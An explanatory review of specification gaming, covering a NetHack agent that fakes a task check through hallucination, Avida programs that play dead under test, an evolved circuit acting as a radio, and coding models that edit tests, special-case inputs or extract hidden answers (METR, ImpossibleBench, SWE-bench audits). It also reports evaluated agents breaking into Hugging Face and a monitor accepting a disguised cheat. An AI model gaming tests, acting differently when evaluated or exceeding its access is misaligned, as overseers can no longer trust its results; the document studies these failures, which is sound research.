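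NetHack shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The researchers collected about 10 million screens from games played by an ordinary agent and drew 500,000 pairs. For each pair, Llama 2 chose the message that suggested better play, or declined to choose. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these choices, with the formula Christiano and colleagues had used for human comparisons. Llama 2 never controlled the agent or observed its training.

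An agent might have repeated one high-reward event forever, like the boat in CoastRunners. To prevent this, the researchers divided each message's reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game, so the second appearance gets an eighth of the first reward. However often a message recurs, its total reward never exceeds about 1.2 times the first. When the researchers removed this rule, agents got stuck trying to use objects that their controls did not let them use.

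With the rule in place, an agent trained only on the message reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also treated the pet that accompanies every player more as a person would. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in over 99% of games, because doing so earns points, while the agent trained on messages did so in about a third.

### The yellow mold

To carry out the exploit, the agent stays on the first level, sometimes for thousands of steps, until it meets a monster called a yellow mold. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes the agent hallucinate for 200 turns, according to the NetHack Wiki. During that time, the game displays each monster as a randomly chosen character. The agent finds another monster and stands next to it without attacking. If the game displays that monster as the Oracle, the attempt succeeds and ends.

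D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (2023), described the exploit in a post, and a reader doubted that it could work so often. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster. If each is equally likely to appear, the chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in *n* turns is

1 − (384/385)ⁿ.

A 30% chance requires 137 turns, and a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive that long beside a monster it wasn't fighting. One of the paper's two lead authors re-examined the agent's behaviour and found that it presses Enter until the Oracle appears. Each press changes the hallucination without using any game time, so the monster can't attack between presses. Based on the reader's figure of 385, the agent has an even chance of seeing the Oracle after 267 presses and a 95% chance after about 1,150.

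The success rate therefore probably depends more on how often the agent survives until it meets a yellow mold than on which hallucinations it happens to get. Klissarov and colleagues do not report why the other attempts failed.

### Seeing something that isn't there

The success check tests whether the display shows the Oracle's symbol in a cell near the agent. It doesn't use the game's own record of which creature is there. The hospital robot's penalty had the same weakness, although that robot gained by hiding people who were present.

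Let *x* be 1 if the person or the Oracle is really nearby and 0 if not, and let *y* be 1 if the observation shows them and 0 if not. The designers want to give a reward of *cx*, but they give *cy*. The agent's undeserved gain is the difference, *c*(*y* − *x*).

| Agent | Reward per report, *c* | Really nearby, *x* | Shown, *y* | Undeserved gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital robot, camera turned away | −50 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
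| NetHack agent, hallucinating | +50 | 0 | 1 | 50 |

The agent gains from missed detections when *c* is negative and from false detections when *c* is positive. Training discourages the opposite error in each case. The robot loses points if its detector mistakes a coat for a person, and the NetHack agent would lose its reward if the display failed to show the real Oracle.

The agent changes how the state of the game appears on the screen, so this exploit is input tampering. D'Oro calls it wireheading, although the agent doesn't overwrite its score or alter the check. The bucket in the tomato-watering gridworld had a similar effect, but researchers had put it there to test for this behaviour, while the yellow mold is an ordinary part of a game that people had played for decades.

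The NetHack agent acts on the same display that the success check uses. Everitt and colleagues' argument implies that this gives the agent some reason to keep the display accurate, since hallucinating makes it harder to tell a weak monster from a dangerous one. But success ends the attempt, so the agent doesn't have to act on the false display for long.

False success can do more harm when the task continues. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that earned rewards for obtaining a series of items, many of which it needed to make later ones. If it clicked on a recipe and closed its inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without being crafted. The reward function counted the item, but the game did not record a crafting event, and the agent couldn't use the item. Without a real crafting table, it could not make a wooden pickaxe or earn the rewards that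 depended on one.

Agents first trained on the first few minutes of human games did not learn this trick. The researchers think this training had made them better at the basic steps of crafting. Dharna and colleagues add that once an agent regularly earns the later rewards, it loses more from the trick than it gains. The Oracle task has no later rewards, so the agent loses nothing by hallucinating success.

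### Why earlier agents missed the exploit

The task contained the faulty check before Klissarov and colleagues used it, but earlier agents had not exploited the flaw. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that the message reward strengthened the agent's search and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

The experiments are consistent with this. An agent trained only on the task reward never found the Oracle, real or hallucinated. Three established methods that reward agents for reaching unfamiliar situations made no meaningful progress. A version of the new method that gave every message the same value didn't either, so Llama 2's preferences evidently mattered. Agents completed the task much more consistently with rewards based on the 70-billion-parameter model than with rewards based on models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

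The messages with the highest rewards suggest a more direct explanation. Many are notices that the player has killed a monster, and two are prompts about whether to eat a corpse. An agent trained on these messages would have practised the first steps of the exploit before it received the 50 points. The agent found the exploit through reinforcement learning, not from Llama 2, which only compared messages.

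A change to the controls may also have contributed to the exploit. In the standard version of the environment, an agent can't eat most of the items it carries, so the researchers added an action that let it eat them. They don't report whether the exploit depended on this action. The action can't fully explain the result, because the other agents in their experiments apparently had the same controls.

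### Two rewards that combine badly

Klissarov and colleagues call the problem misalignment by composition. They mean that an agent can learn unwanted behaviour from a combination of rewards, although each reward leads to acceptable behaviour when used alone. On the Oracle task, the combined reward was

0.1 × message reward + 10 × task reward.

Reaching the Oracle therefore added 10 × 50 = 500. A message with a reward of 1 added 0.1 the first time it appeared, so the agent would have needed 5,000 different ones to match that. Once the agent had found a way to trigger the task reward, the scoring strongly favoured that behaviour.

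D'Oro explains that the message reward gave the agent abilities it could not have learned from the task reward alone. The agent learned to survive and fight from the message reward, but only the task reward gave it a reason to look for the Oracle. It could then use its new abilities to exploit the check.

Adding the message reward to the task reward can make the exploit much easier to find, because the agent must succeed at several stages in a row and its chances at each stage multiply. Suppose it must survive until a yellow mold appears, kill and eat the mold, and then stand next to a monster without attacking. If its chances at these three stages were 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 with the task reward alone, it would find the exploit once in 10 million attempts. If the message reward raised the first two chances to 1 in 5, the agent would find the exploit once in 2,500 attempts, and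 training could begin to reinforce it.

The task reward seemed harmless by itself only because the agent never earned it. D'Oro counts that agent's behaviour as aligned but acknowledges that it was incompetent. However, the reward's check would already have accepted a hallucinated Oracle, and another method of teaching the agent to survive and fight might have exposed the same fault. The case is therefore weaker evidence that two sound rewards can combine badly, since one of them was already faulty. It does show that testing each reward separately can miss such a fault.

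The extra skills did not always lead to the exploit. The researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2, calling the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asking the model to comment on its uncertainty, but kept the meaning almost the same. An agent trained with the resulting rewards learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real Oracle, even though the faulty success check had not changed. The researchers found no significant difference in the ordinary game score between the two wordings.

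D'Oro concludes that engineers might find it very hard to predict whether such a system will behave as intended. If the researchers had used only the second wording, they might never have noticed that the check was wrong. D'Oro also suspects that similar problems could arise in chat systems, which developers often train on several rewards at once, but the post includes no experiment to test this.

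### Correcting the check

Klissarov and colleagues then changed the task so that standing next to the Oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. With both rewards, the agent still solved the task, though less often than before, so it could learn to reach the real Oracle when the hallucination no longer earned the 50 points.

The researchers call this version "un-hackable", but the new condition rules out only one way of producing a false display. Checking the game's record of the creature's identity would be a more general fix, because the agent could not change that record by changing the screen.

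Even without access to that record, a better check could have rejected the false Oracle. While the agent is hallucinating, "Hallu" appears at the bottom of the screen. The real Oracle also never moves, according to NetHack Wiki's *Oracle (monster)*, so she can't turn up on the first level. Hibbard's proposal to base rewards on an agent's beliefs would work here if those beliefs accounted for the rules of the game. The agent would then assign zero probability to the real Oracle being beside it on the first level, however often it pressed Enter.

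## Evolved programs and circuits that pass the fitness test

The NetHack agent needed many games to learn its exploit. Evolutionary search can produce similar exploits even if no candidate learns anything, because it copies the candidates that pass the fitness test and deletes the rest. In one experiment, self-copying programs evolved to stop copying whenever the system tested their speed. In another, evolved circuits scored well as signal generators by picking up radio waves from nearby computers.

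### A ban on faster copying

Avida is a software platform for studying evolution. Its digital organisms are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, or mutations. Researchers give the programs numbers at regular intervals, and the system speeds up the copying of any program that processes them usefully, such as by adding two together (Discover, 2005). Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so nobody has to choose which ones reproduce.

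Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, wanted to study a different advantage, robustness to mutation. A slower program can outcompete a faster one if mutations harm it less, an idea that a Caltech press release calls "survival of the flattest." Suppose one program makes ten copies in the time another makes six. If mutations cripple 80% of the fast program's copies but only half of the slow one's, the fast program is left with two working copies and the slow one with three.

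To study this effect separately, Ofria tried to stop the programs from getting faster (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2018). Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and left the others in the population.

Copying speeds remained constant for a while, as Ofria expected. Then they began to rise.

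### Playing dead

Ofria eventually discovered that his test environment supplied the same numbers every time, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. A program that made no copies in the test was not faster than its parent, so the system kept it, and outside the test it copied itself faster than its parent had.

The two published accounts differ slightly. Lehman and colleagues write that the programs stopped copying themselves, while Ofria told Discover that they stopped processing numbers. Either response would have let them pass the test, because processing numbers made them faster.

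A program needs very little code to recognise such a test. If the test always began with the number 12, for example, one instruction that gave a different result for 12 than for most other numbers could be enough. A mutation that made the program skip its number-processing code whenever it got that result would hide the improvement.

Halting completely may also have protected a program's descendants. If the system measured parents in the same test, a program that made no copies there would have a recorded speed of zero. Descendants that inherited the halt would also score zero, so the test could not reject any of their later improvements.

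The test deletes mutants according to how they behave in isolation, but they spread according to how they behave in the main population:

| Speed in the test | Speed in the main population | What happens to the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Survives without an advantage |
| Faster | Unchanged | Deleted |
| Faster | Faster | Deleted |
| Unchanged or zero | Faster | Survives and spreads |

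Imagine a population of a million in which 10,000 mutants copy themselves 20% faster than the rest everywhere, including in the test, and one other mutant does so everywhere except in the test. Without the test, that one mutant would have no advantage over the 10,000, and its descendants would remain a tiny minority. But the test deletes the 10,000. The remaining mutant's descendants then outgrow the rest of the population by 20% per generation and make up half of it after about 76 generations.

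A stricter limit would not help. Even if the system deleted every mutant that was 1% faster in the test, it would keep one that showed no improvement there.

Many evolved exploits behave the same way outside the test as in it. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, once changed a sorting program so that it always returned an empty list. The tests accepted this because nothing in the list was out of order. Users of that program would also get an empty list and would notice immediately. Ofria, by contrast, noticed the Avida exploit only because he was also recording copying speeds outside the test.

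### Passing the test by chance

Ofria next gave the test environment numbers from the same random distribution as the main population. This helped, but the programs still got faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped a task would only have missed the speed-up, though in some retellings the programs play dead at random. The random numbers could have determined when a program performed a task, for instance only when the first number was even.

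A mutant that performs the task half the time has an even chance of passing. The system tests only mutants, so if this one passes, its exact copies are not tested. Descendants that mutate again are tested, however, so the strategy carries a continuing risk of failure.

Let *p* be the probability that a program performs the task on any occasion, and let *m* be how many times faster it copies itself when it does. If an ordinary program has a speed of 1, this one has an average speed of 1 + *p*(*m* − 1). Let *u* be the share of copies that contain a mutation and therefore face the test. The system deletes a fraction *p* of those, so the program's rate of producing surviving copies is

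[1 + *p*(*m* − 1)] × (1 − *up*).

An ordinary program's rate is 1, leaving aside harmful mutations, which affect both. The random strategy therefore spreads if

*m* > 1 + *u*/(1 − *up*).

For a program that performs the task half the time, the results are:

| Copies that face the test | Copies that survive | Speed-up needed from the task |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 95% | 1.11 times |
| 20% | 90% | 1.22 times |
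| 50% | 75% | 1.67 times |
| 100% | 50% | 3 times |

If the task doubles copying speed and a fifth of copies face the test, the program's rate is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and it spreads quickly. If every copy faces the test, its rate is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and it dies out. To make up for losing half its copies, it would need an average speed of more than 2. Since it performs the task only half the time, the task would have to more than triple its speed.

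Evolution can also adjust how often a program takes the risk. When every copy faces the test and the task triples copying speed, a program that performs the task half the time only breaks even. One that performs it a quarter of the time copies 1.5 times as fast on average and survives the test 75% of the time, so its net rate is 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 and it spreads.

Repeating the test would make the strategy less effective but might not end it. A program that performs the task half the time would pass ten tests in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, while one that performs it 5% of the time would pass all ten about 60% of the time. If performing the task doubled a program's speed and one copy in 20 contained a mutation, the latter program would still outgrow ordinary programs by about 3% per generation.

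In another experiment described by Lehman and colleagues, randomising the test did solve the problem. Researchers wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison, but always presented the two in alternation. The successful networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Once the researchers randomised the order, this trick no longer worked, because a network that ignored the objects would often eat poison. Randomising had failed with the Avida programs because they only had to look slow during a single trial, which they could manage by luck.

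Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. Behaving differently in a test no longer helped a program, because deletion now depended on the same copying speed that would have helped it spread. Lehman and colleagues call the fix successful but don't report copying speeds before or after it.

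### Dating the experiment

The programs must have played dead by January 2005, when the journalist Zimmer (2005) announced his cover story for the February issue of Discover, in which Ofria describes the experiment. Some accounts incorrectly date the experiment to 2011.

Lehman and colleagues connect the story with *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, which Claus Wilke, Ofria and three others published in *Nature* in July 2001. The paper reports on 40 pairs of populations that evolved under identical conditions except for their mutation rates. The incident itself may have happened somewhat earlier or later than 2001. The Discover article places it "not long ago".

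The story comes from Ofria's own recollection, which is better evidence than most laboratory folklore. He co-wrote the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which presents 32 anecdotes selected from first-hand reports.

### An oscillator without capacitors

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a signal repeating 25,000 times per second. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. Layzell hoped evolution could find a design without them. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment and its unexpected result.

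Layzell tested the candidate designs as physical circuits, using ten transistors plugged into a board of programmable switches. For each design, a computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and measured the circuit's output. It then used the best designs to produce the next generation. Because the circuits were physical, the evolved designs could depend on properties of the components that a simulation would have left out.

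The score for each circuit was

*a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ/*f*ₘₐₓ) × (*f*ₜₐᵣgₑₜ − |*f*ₜₐᵣgₑₜ − *f*|).

Here *a* is the average amplitude, or strength, of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and *k* is a constant that converts frequency into volts, with 25 kHz corresponding to 3 volts. The computer took 20 samples 100 microseconds apart, so it scored each circuit on 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

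The three terms reward different things:

- **Amplitude**, *a*, rewards a strong output of any kind, including noise.
- **Steadiness**, *f*ₘᵢₙ/*f*ₘₐₓ, compares the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples. It equals 1 if the frequency never changes.
- **Closeness to the target** is highest at 25 kHz and falls to zero at 0 and 50 kHz.

Layzell rewarded noise because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary experiments he had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, which gave evolution nothing to build on. Like the NetHack researchers, whose agents almost never reached the Oracle, he added a reward for something easier.

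### How a radio scored well

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well too. Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope and found that their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

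The amplitude term rewarded circuits for amplifying signals they picked up. The device that measured frequency registered nothing below 10 millivolts, so a circuit with a very weak output could earn points only for amplitude. Every improvement in amplification raised that part of its score, whatever the circuit was amplifying. Once a picked-up signal exceeded 10 millivolts, the other two terms began to add points as well.

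Those two terms could then supply nearly all of the score. Suppose a circuit picks up a signal that averages 24 kHz and drifts between 23.5 and 24.5 kHz during the 2 milliseconds, and its output is 30 millivolts. If the formula counts amplitude in volts, the circuit scores

0.03 + (23.5/24.5) × 2.88 = 2.79.

A perfectly steady oscillator with the right frequency and an output of 100 millivolts scores 0.1 + 3 = 3.1. The radio scores only 10% less, although amplitude contributes just 1% of its points.

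A longer measurement would have revealed the difference. If the radio's frequency ranged from 5 to 45 kHz over a full second, with the same average, its steadiness would fall to 0.11 and its score to about 0.35. But this check would work only because the radio signals were unsteady. A circuit that picked up a constant 25 kHz signal could get the maximum score however long the measurement lasted, because the score did not depend on whether the circuit generated the signal itself.

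Layzell gave circuits no points for frequency unless their output was above 60 Hz, so that they could not score by picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity. The signals from the computers were well above this threshold.

To receive radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. Evolution made the aerial from the metal tracks on the circuit board and connected it to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near the circuit. Layzell had intended the tracks and switches only to connect the transistors, but the test measured the whole apparatus, so evolution could use any part of it.

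### Circuits that depended on the laboratory

Some circuits that did oscillate also relied on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that worked only when attached to the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because current flowed through it. Other oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again, with the iron on or off, only when the computer reset the switches in the original order.

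Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that could tell a high tone from a low one. Lehman and colleagues recount that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on quirks of the particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, its performance got worse.

These circuits did what the designers had asked, but only under the test conditions. The selection process did not favour circuits that would also work elsewhere. Bird and Layzell compare them to organisms in stable environments, which can thrive by specialising, while organisms in variable environments need more general solutions. By the same reasoning, designers could test each candidate on several boards, in different rooms, and with nearby computers switched off.

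Testing on several boards would have ruled out some of Layzell's successes. When he replaced the transistors in an evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%, so such a test might have rejected it. Tighter constraints can also prevent useful discoveries. Bird and Layzell valued the radio because evolution had created a sensor that nobody had specified. They knew of only one comparable earlier device, an electrochemical system that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958 and trained to distinguish two tones.

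### Selection without intention

Random copying errors produced programs that happened to respond differently to the test's numbers, and the system kept them because they passed. A program could not learn from failing, since the system deleted it, and it could pass without any knowledge of the test. In Discover, Ofria imagines his programs deciding, "Let's play dead," which describes the result vividly but is misleading about the cause, because no program decided anything.

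The radio is an even simpler case because it consisted of transistors, switches and metal tracks, with no representation of Layzell or his score. Evolution did not plan either exploit. Lehman and colleagues point out that it lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity, and each step towards an exploit has to survive selection based on its immediate effect. Layzell's amplitude term made this possible for the radio by rewarding weak amplifiers long before they could earn points for frequency.

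*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) lists the Avida case alongside the diesel emissions scandal, in which people had fitted cars with software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. The paper notes that an evaluator can also be deceived when nobody has deliberately arranged it, and possibly when the AI is not strategic. Behaving differently in a test is therefore weak evidence of intention by itself. This also matters for language models, which can respond differently when they recognise an evaluation, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains.

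Evolutionary search still produces programs that exploit flaws in their tests. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves AI agents. One agent got a perfect score by removing the log markers used to detect fabricated tool use.

Researchers can look for test-specific behaviour without knowing whether anyone intended it. Measuring a car's emissions on the road would reveal it in the cheating software, just as tracking lines of descent revealed it in the Avida programs. This works because both methods measure the relevant behaviour where it normally occurs.

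## Language models and the tests that grade their code

Programmers check software with automatic tests, and AI companies use similar tests to train and grade language models that write code. A test runs the model's program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Avida's evolving programs could get past their fitness test only by playing dead, but a coding model can often edit the file that contains its test.

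### A reward function among the project's files

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The reward for conversation often comes from a model trained on people's choices between responses. For code, developers can reward the model for passing tests, which take few resources to run and need no human judge.

In a typical task, the model receives a description of a bug and a copy of the project. It reads files, runs commands, edits the code and submits its work. It earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. An attempt with reward *r* gets the advantage

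*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem it can't yet solve. Seven honest attempts fail, and one passes because the model altered the test. The average reward is 1/8, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6, while each honest attempt gets about −0.4. On a problem where four honest attempts pass, three fail and one cheats, the cheating attempt gets the same advantage as each honest success, about 0.8. If all eight pass, the rewards are identical and the algorithm learns nothing from them. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on problems that the model can't solve otherwise.

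The tests that grade a coding model are both its reward function and part of its environment. In CoastRunners, the agent could exploit the scoring rule but could not change it. A coding model with permission to edit the project can not only tamper with the rule's inputs but also change the rule itself, for example by editing a test's expected answer or deleting a failing test.

A model can also leave the test alone and special-case its inputs, which means writing a program that recognises those inputs and returns the expected outputs. The test still works as designed, but it checks only a few inputs, and the program may be useless on all the others. Or the model may copy a stored answer it finds in the project's files or on the internet. Copied code may work well for a user, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the model could have written it.

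In Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model had to write a program that compresses data. Its compressor saved the data uncompressed in a separate file and returned a short string, and its decompressor read the file back.

### METR's report of 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collected many such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Some came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a program run faster. In one case, OpenAI's o3 altered the function that reads the clock so that the scoring program measured the wrong time.

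METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, but in only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks. METR suggested that the rates may differ because RE-Bench lets the model see the scoring code. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Because the rate varies so much between task sets, a single figure for a model means little without a description of the tasks.

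METR also tried adding requests to the instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

| Request added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---:|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

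None of METR's requests brought the cheating rate below 70%. If the model had simply misunderstood what the designers wanted, it should have cheated less once METR asked it to use the intended methods.

### Tasks that a model can pass only by cheating

Researchers who want to count cheating on an ordinary benchmark have to read long records of what a model did, or trust another model to do so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. Any attempt that passes must have violated the description.

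One task is to write a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that meet two conditions. In the "one-off" version, the researchers change the required answer for one range from 2, which is correct, to 3. In the "conflicting" version, they keep the original test and add another with a different required answer for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both.

The benchmark has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in open-source projects. Each task comes in both versions. A language model altered the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the known correct repair and the unrepaired code failed the altered tests. They could not run this check for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

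In the main experiments, the models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. GPT-5 nevertheless cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, where it worked on a single file without extra tools.

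Changes to the set-up had large effects:

| Change | Tasks (conflicting version) | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Strictest instructions instead of looser ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
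| An option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

METR's requests had hardly any effect, while the strictest instructions from Zhong and colleagues almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the simpler tasks. One possible reason is that METR told the model only what to avoid, whereas Zhong's team also told it what to do when it couldn't succeed honestly. Giving GPT-5 the option to stop lowered its cheating rate on the harder tasks far more than strict wording did, which supports this explanation. But the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

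Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored most of the lost performance. Read-only access worked best on models that cheated mainly by editing tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in over 79% of the cheating that Zhong and colleagues classified on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. One such method is to write a program that counts how often the test has called it and gives a different answer the second time.

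A second language model, used as a monitor to read the records, caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, depending on which model was used. In one case that the monitor missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and justified it as "backward compatibility", which the monitor accepted. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether Claude made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

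ImpossibleBench measures how often a model cheats when it has no honest way to pass, not how often it cheats in everyday work. Transluce, a research organisation, looked at records of people using coding agents. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work, with flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with ImpossibleBench's rates, because Transluce looked for a different set of behaviours and had no altered tests to settle doubtful cases.

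### Tests that reject correct work

Unlike the tests that Zhong and colleagues broke on purpose, some tests in ordinary benchmarks are broken by accident. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified (27.6%), chosen because models often failed them. The audit found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the full benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

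A test can reject correct code because it checks for a detail missing from the task description. Suppose a user files a bug report requesting an error message when someone enters a negative number. A programmer fixes the bug by adding the message "value must be positive", but the test still fails because it checks for the exact words "negative values not allowed".

This fault makes an honest model look less able than it is. If all 82 faulty tests rejected its repairs, it could score no more than 83.6% even if it fixed every bug. A less skilled model could score higher if it had already seen the original repairs and could reproduce their wording, and OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. During training, the same kind of test would penalize correct repairs and reward guesses about what the test's author had in mind.

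OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. In 2026 it also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. Like Verified, SWE-bench Pro has tests that reject correct work. It can also give too much credit. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts at the benchmark by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

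One of these faults lowers a score and the other raises it, so they can offset each other. A model that solves 70% of the problems, loses 10 percentage points to faulty tests and gains 10 by copying answers still scores 70%. Someone who saw only the total would have no reason to suspect either fault.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Summary of METR's Predeployment Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gives OpenAI's model a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated.

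Invented results show how the estimates can differ so much:

| Length of task | Honest success | Honest failure | Cheated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 hours | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 16 hours | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| 64 hours | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 256 hours | 10% | 40% | 50% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls below 50% between 4 and 16 hours, which puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours. If the evaluator excludes attempts that involve cheating, 50 of every 100 attempts at 64-hour tasks remain, and the model succeeds in 25 of them, so its horizon is 64 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 60% at 256 hours, so the horizon is beyond the longest task.

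Each way of scoring the cheating attempts relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, although it may have been able to solve some of them. Leaving them out assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. Counting them as successes assumes the exploit demonstrates the skill METR wanted to measure. More runs would not show which choice is right, because the disagreement is over how to count the attempts.

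Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, and that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. On one task, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Other companies' models also behaved this way. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Rogero cites the Frontier Risk Report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode task set.

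In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was scoring on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Some accounts say the agents wanted the solution to one of the benchmark's tests, and Rogero writes that they were apparently seeking to cheat on their assigned tests. In August, METR's investigators said they thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Developers could keep the answer key out of reach, but agents that want to know how the scorer works would still have a reason to look for the scorer.

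### The gridworlds in text

Experiments on commercial models can't show how much of this behaviour comes from training on a score, because the companies do not publish full details of their training. Çağatan and Zhao trained small open models to investigate that question. Besides the boat race, they used the gridworld Absent Supervisor, in which the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. In the original design by Leike and colleagues, a supervisor is present in half the attempts, and the agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile only when the supervisor is there. The hidden measure deducts 30 points for every crossing.

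A model that always takes the shortcut escapes the penalty in half its attempts, so its visible reward should exceed its hidden reward by 0.5 × 30 = 15 on average. The measured gaps are close to that:

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden reward | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
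| Qwen2.5-7B after training, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 | about 15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | about 40 | about 25 | about 15 |

The first four models received no training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao count their results as specification gaming, but this is debatable because the instructions described only the grid, the agent and the available moves, not rewards or forbidden tiles. The models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, as someone would if they didn't know it was forbidden.

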